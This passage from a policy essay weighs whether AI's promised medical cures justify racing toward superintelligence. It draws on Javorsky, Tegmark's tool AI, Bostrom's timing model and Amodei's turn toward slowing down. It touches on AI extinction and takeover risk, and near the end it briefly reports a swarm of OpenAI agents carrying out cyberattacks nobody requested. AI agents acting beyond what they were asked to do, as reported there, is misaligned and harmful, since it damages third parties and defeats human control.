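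One reader replied to Teslo on Asimov Press that she was thinking of narrow systems for finding drug candidates, while Amodei means an AI at least as good as the best researchers. Such an AI might invent accurate simulations, or grow individual organs in the lab to test drugs on. That could make *f* much smaller, and Greenblatt expects stronger AI to get past today's bottlenecks for the same reason. But regulators would need evidence that the substitutes predict what happens in people, and for diseases that progress slowly, that evidence would again take a long time to collect.

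By June 2026, Amodei was putting more weight on the regulatory problem. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that drugs with larger effects would make some trials smaller and quicker without reform, but that otherwise AI would "jam or overload" the system. He wants regulators to start setting standards for AI toxicity predictions, surrogate endpoints, and control groups built from data instead of newly recruited patients. Teslo would rather make small early trials easier to start, as Australia does, because AI can't design very good drugs without data from people. Under either approach, reaching one year per drug depends on governments as well as on AI.

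### Javorsky's evidence on cancer

Javorsky makes the broadest claim of the four. In her summary of the essay, she writes that grand challenges are "data-limited, regulation-limited, and incentive-limited", not limited by intelligence. She is arguing against the promises companies make for superintelligence, but if she is right, Amodei's powerful AI, which needn't be as capable, wouldn't do any better.

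Her evidence for this is uneven. Javorsky writes that medical knowledge took 50 years to double in the 1950s and, by some estimates, only 73 days by 2020, but that cancer mortality has barely improved. The Center for Humane Technology later added a correction to its interview, tracing the 73-day figure to a 2011 paper that gives no method for it and could only have been guessing about 2020. The figure is also hard to believe, since five doublings a year would mean that people learned 31 times as much about medicine in one year as in all of history before it. Even a real surge in publications wouldn't show that researchers are good at connecting the findings, which is the skill Amodei thinks is scarce.

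Cancer mortality has also fallen. Amodei's figure of 2% a year compounds to a 45% drop over thirty years. Some of that drop came from people smoking less, so it overstates the progress of treatment, but it is still a large improvement.

Javorsky has stronger evidence on esophageal cancer, which killed her father. The five-year survival rate was 20% in the tables she consulted when he was diagnosed, and 21.9% fourteen years later. But this is one of more than 200 cancers, and survival rates for others have improved much more. The Center for Humane Technology corrected her statement that medicine has never cured a complex chronic disease, citing hepatitis C and some leukemias.

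Her point about regulation is stronger. Javorsky notes that the US Food and Drug Administration still judges a drug by its average effect, under a framework from 1962, so a drug that works remarkably well in 30% of patients may fail. If the other 70% get no benefit, the average effect is only 30% as large, and the trial needs about 11 times as many patients to detect it. But more intelligence could partly solve this problem. If an AI could predict which patients would respond, researchers could run a small trial on them alone.

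To show the effect of incentives, she cites halicin, an antibiotic that researchers discovered with AI and validated in 2020. Patients still can't get it, which she blames on antibiotics being unprofitable. Doctors have to use new ones sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant. But that was only six years ago, and a drug typically spends 7 to 8 years in the regulatory pipeline, so the delay alone is weak evidence that incentives are to blame. The incentives are also different for cancer, where a course of CAR-T therapy can cost more than $400,000.

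The AI critic Gary Marcus repeats an example from Javorsky's essay in *F Cancer* (2026). The cancer drug tanespimycin was difficult to make and too close to the end of its patent to justify further investment. Marcus agrees with much of her argument and calls Amodei's claims about doubling lifespan "deluded". But he thinks she underrates the need for better algorithms, because today's AI is still poor at reasoning about chemistry and biology.

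Marcus has a point. According to Teslo, about 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail, most often because they don't work or aren't safe. Companies are choosing the wrong molecules, or the wrong patients, at enormous expense. Better data would help, but so would a better understanding of the data they have. Javorsky shows that a good drug can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with science, but not that medicine already has as much intelligence as it can use.

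### Mathematics moved faster than medicine

Javorsky told the Center for Humane Technology that AI should do much better in mathematics and physics, where people know the rules, than in biology. Her interviewer, Tristan Harris, pointed out that AI had recently solved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left open decades ago.

This supports Amodei's view that some fields are short of talent. Mathematical problems that had been open for decades were solved once AI was good enough, and some discoveries in biology, such as CRISPR, were also delayed until someone made a connection. But a mathematician can check a proof without growing cells or recruiting patients. In the drug example's terms, *f* is close to zero in mathematics, so results in mathematics can't show how small it could become in medicine.

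The critics can reply that faster thinking would only move the bottleneck to testing. Javorsky said in the same interview that AI is flooding the system with new molecules, but nobody can scale up the number of patients in trials or the supply of tumor samples. If AI saved every scientist seven hours of a 45-hour week but experiments took as long as before, scientists could produce ideas about 18% faster and the backlog of untested hypotheses would grow.

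This also follows from Amodei's idea of marginal returns to intelligence. Powerful AI would produce far more hypotheses than an assistant that saves a few hours a week, so the backlog of untested ideas would grow even faster unless the AI also found ways to run more and better experiments. When Transformer's article appeared, no drug that its makers described as discovered by AI had reached the market.

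## Whether the promise of cures justifies racing

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei calls for "scaling quickly" as part of his plan for democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, not as part of his medical argument. The democracies would use AI to achieve military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that support them. Those benefits would presumably include cures, so medicine would be a reward for allies.

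One LessWrong commenter thought the essay was selective publicity, and believed Amodei had asked himself which of his views would help build "a positive narrative for AI" instead of which ones an ordinary person most needed to know. The commenter reported that the word "extinction" appeared nowhere on Anthropic's website or Amodei's. The company wrote about "catastrophic" risks, a term that can also cover $100 million in damage. Yet the chief executive of Anthropic, which sells AI, had now published a long, readable account of what AI could do for health and poverty.

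Others replied that Amodei opens the essay by saying how much he worries about the risks. They pointed out that he mentioned existential risk in his 2023 testimony to Congress and signed a public statement about that risk. Drake Thomas of Anthropic said that, as far as he knew, Amodei believed everything in the essay.

These replies show that Amodei hadn't hidden his views, though far fewer people probably read congressional testimony than an essay about curing cancer. The commenter was sarcastic about the idea that Amodei would soon publish an equally thorough account of the existential threats. Fifteen months later he did publish one, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which describes several ways AI could decide to exterminate humanity.

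### Tegmark's alternative

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, where Javorsky works, attacked the call for speed in *The Hopium Wars*, posted on LessWrong in October 2024. Tegmark thinks the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes, unlike an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He argues that people are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and that if the United States scales quickly, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

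A reader who fears dictatorship more than runaway AI might still want to race, and one commenter under the post suspected that this was the real disagreement. The commenter put Amodei's P(doom), the probability that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, at 5 to 25%, and guessed that Amodei sees a 50 to 75% chance of permanent authoritarian rule if nobody acts to prevent it.

Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people reach specific goals. He would go "full steam ahead" with tools that meet national safety standards. Developers would have to keep AGI off the market until they could quantify its safety, as nuclear engineers must show that a reactor's chance of melting down is less than one in a million per year. He thinks AGI would add little for now to what tool AI can deliver, and that it would be worth waiting "another couple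 of decades" for a safe version.

Whether tool AI could deliver most of the cures depends on what counts as a tool. Tegmark defines tool AI as AI that people can control, however capable it is. If developers learned to control Amodei's virtual biologist, it would be tool AI, and Tegmark would be right by definition. His claim is more interesting when limited to AI that people can already control. His medical example, work that had just won a Nobel Prize, is apparently AlphaFold. AlphaFold speeds up one step of drug research, but it doesn't plan experiments or invent new instruments, which Amodei's forecast requires AI to do. More general AI agents could do more of this work, but they are harder to control.

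Patients lose little by waiting for AGI if Javorsky is right that intelligence isn't the main bottleneck in medicine, but they lose a great deal if Mowshowitz is right that research could go extremely fast. At today's rate, about 1.2 billion people would die in twenty years, and Tegmark doesn't estimate how many of them tool AI would save.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), contains the most detailed argument for speed. The argument surprised many readers because Bostrom had done more than almost anyone to draw attention to the danger of human extinction.

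Some critics compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom compares it to heart surgery on a patient with advanced coronary disease, who might die on the operating table but has only months to live without the operation. Bostrom thinks everyone is in a similar position, since 170,000 people die every day and the rest will die within a few decades. He responds to the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by saying that everyone also dies if nobody builds it.

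He takes a person-affecting view, which means that he judges the choice only by its effects on people who already exist. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it, where P(doom) is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching raises people's life expectancy if

P(doom) < 1 − (years left without AI ÷ years left with AI)

Bostrom estimates that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. The break-even risk of death is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives roughly the same expected years as living 40 years for certain.

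The 97% limit depends on curing aging, the boldest of the medical promises. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. Amodei's lifespan of 150 would leave a 35-year-old 115 years to live, making the limit 65%. The speed of the cures matters much less. Even if they arrived ten years after the launch, the limit would drop only to about 96%, as long as they then stopped people from aging. Someone who accepts Bostrom's reasoning therefore doesn't need Amodei's schedule to be right.

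### What a year of delay costs

Few people want to give up superintelligence forever. In Bostrom's reading, even Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a global ban, seem to favor building it eventually. The practical choice is usually between launching now and launching later, and the 97% limit doesn't show which is better. A patient who would accept a 20% risk of dying in surgery should still wait a month if a much better surgeon is about to arrive.

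At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose P(doom) is 20%. The people who die during a year's delay would have had an 80% chance of surviving an immediate launch, so the expected loss from the delay is 80% of 0.75%, or 0.6% of the population. On this simplified calculation, the delay saves lives overall if it cuts P(doom) for everyone else by more than about 0.6 percentage points, from 20% to below 19.4%.

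This calculation assumes that a successful launch would save everyone who is still alive, and it leaves out future generations and every danger except AI and ordinary death. But it shows why people with different estimates of the risk disagree about speed. If P(doom) is 1%, a year's delay has to eliminate about three quarters of the risk to be worth it, compared with about 3% of the risk if P(doom) is 20%.

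Bostrom works out the best waiting time for different levels of risk and rates of safety progress. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before he adds further complications:

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | P(doom) of 5% today | P(doom) of 20% today | P(doom) of 50% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
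| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years |

Slow safety progress favors launching early because waiting does little to reduce the risk. With no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately, even at a P(doom) of 95%. Very fast progress also shortens the wait because the safety work is soon finished.

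These waits are probably too short. To get an average of 40 years left, Bostrom makes the simplifying assumption that 2.5% of people die each year, more than three times the actual share. At a P(doom) of 20%, a year's delay then has to cut the risk by about 1.9 points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.6 at the actual death rate. Using the actual rate in the same model lengthens the 8-month wait to about 11 years and the 2.6-year wait to 4.4 years. Those waits are somewhat too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

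Bostrom adds that researchers will probably make the fastest safety progress just after they have an AGI to study. If so, it makes sense to reach AGI quickly and pause before deploying it fully, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his eight scenarios, the best pause at a P(doom) of 20% ranges from zero to 1.3 years.

Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. Governments might pause too early and lose public support for a later pause that would do more good. Development might move to the military or to less careful countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. If a pause doesn't reduce the risk, the deaths that occur during it bring no benefit. Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, though he notes that the current lead is only a few months. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular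 policy on its own.

### Consent, future generations and the 97%

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objected in *Full speed ahead!* (2026) that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he doubts that they would. If you asked an average person what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%.

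Bostrom does consider a milder version of this. He accepts that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, so he models people who value each extra year less than the one before. That makes them more cautious, but at a P(doom) of 20% the waits are still about two years or less.

Häggström also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. Häggström recalls that Bostrom once valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at at least 100 million lives, more than the 62 million people who die in a year. On that view, cutting risk by a millionth of a point would justify a year's delay, instead of the 0.6 points otherwise required. Bostrom acknowledges this omission, but Häggström thinks doing so lets him disown the reckless conclusions while still publishing them.

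Consent is also difficult to apply, because nobody asks dying patients whether they agree to a slowdown. A LessWrong commenter who welcomed Bostrom's paper argued that a pause would probably cause "grave harm to billions of currently living people" by delaying medical progress, and that the forum treats this point as taboo. Another commenter disputed the word "harm", arguing that a factory that gives you cancer has harmed you, but a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure has not. The first commenter replied that a government forcing AI companies to stop is more like someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head.

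The surgeon comparison works if the operation is safe for everyone else, but the operation in dispute might kill the patient and everyone in the hospital. The commenter admitted that the case for going faster depends largely on the risk being low, and a third person pointed out that extinction would also shorten the lives of people alive today.

Another LessWrong commenter compared the 97% limit to killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom's simple rule treats this trade as equal to a 97% chance that everyone dies, and nearly everyone would find the trade horrible. The commenter added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because the surviving 3% in the trade could rebuild.

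Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The rule shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and he thought there might be moral reasons to treat deliberately killing people differently from allowing technology to advance. This is a fair defense of the paper, but in making it he concedes the commenter's main point, that a higher life expectancy isn't enough to justify a gamble. The commenter also noted that in the more detailed models, the best time to launch can come while the risk is still high. If P(doom) starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, it comes when P(doom) is 32%.

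Another criticism in the discussion was that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow aging without superintelligence. He grants that this could change the answer a great deal. He writes that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most of them would live to see it. Tegmark's tool AI would be especially valuable in this case, since any progress it made against aging would also give people more time to make AGI safe. Bostrom doubts that AI short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because treatments need long trials and then have to reach most of the world.

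He also expects the old and the sick to want superintelligence sooner than other people, since they have less time to wait. But not all of them do. In June 2026, one of Amodei's former mentees, who has a high inherited risk of cancer, published an essay called *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*.

### Amodei turns toward a slowdown

In January 2026 Amodei still thought that "stopping or even substantially slowing" AI was "fundamentally untenable". His reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology* were again geopolitical. If one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if all the democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought only "a slight moderation" was possible, in which democracies would deny those countries chips and use part of their lead to build AI more carefully. This argument would apply equally to an AI with no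 medical uses. Amodei also included rapid progress in biology among the risks, because attempts to make people smarter might also make them unstable or hungry for power.

Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), wrote that Amodei "essentially affirms his commitment to racing". He thought the world was on a path likely to kill everyone, and complained that Amodei didn't even discuss preparing to slow down later if necessary. He was more enthusiastic than Amodei about medicine. He dismissed as science fiction the worry that longer lives might make people unstable, and said the alternative is a death rate of 100%. Amodei had raised that worry about higher intelligence, not longer lives. Mowshowitz wants the cures very much, but he objects to racing because he expects it to kill the people waiting for them.

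By September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He acknowledged what patients stand to gain from AI, and mentioned that he had survived an early-stage cancer that doctors couldn't have treated fifty years ago. But he believed that even an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

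In the simplified calculation, about 1.5% of the people alive today would die because of a two-year delay to the cures. If P(doom) is 20%, the delay would have to lower it by about 1.2 percentage points to be worth it, and Amodei evidently hopes for a much larger reduction. The delay could also lead to fewer deaths than this, because he wants companies to keep training models, only more slowly, and researchers could go on using the models they have. If clinical trials are the main bottleneck, slowing AI by a year might delay the cures by less than a year.

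Amodei (2026) still opposes a general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The cures are therefore part of his case against a pause, but he doesn't use them to argue for going as fast as possible.

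Amodei's position is now close to Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but that slowing down makes sense now that models can. But he wants Anthropic to stay near the front, where it has the most influence on how other companies behave, and he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".
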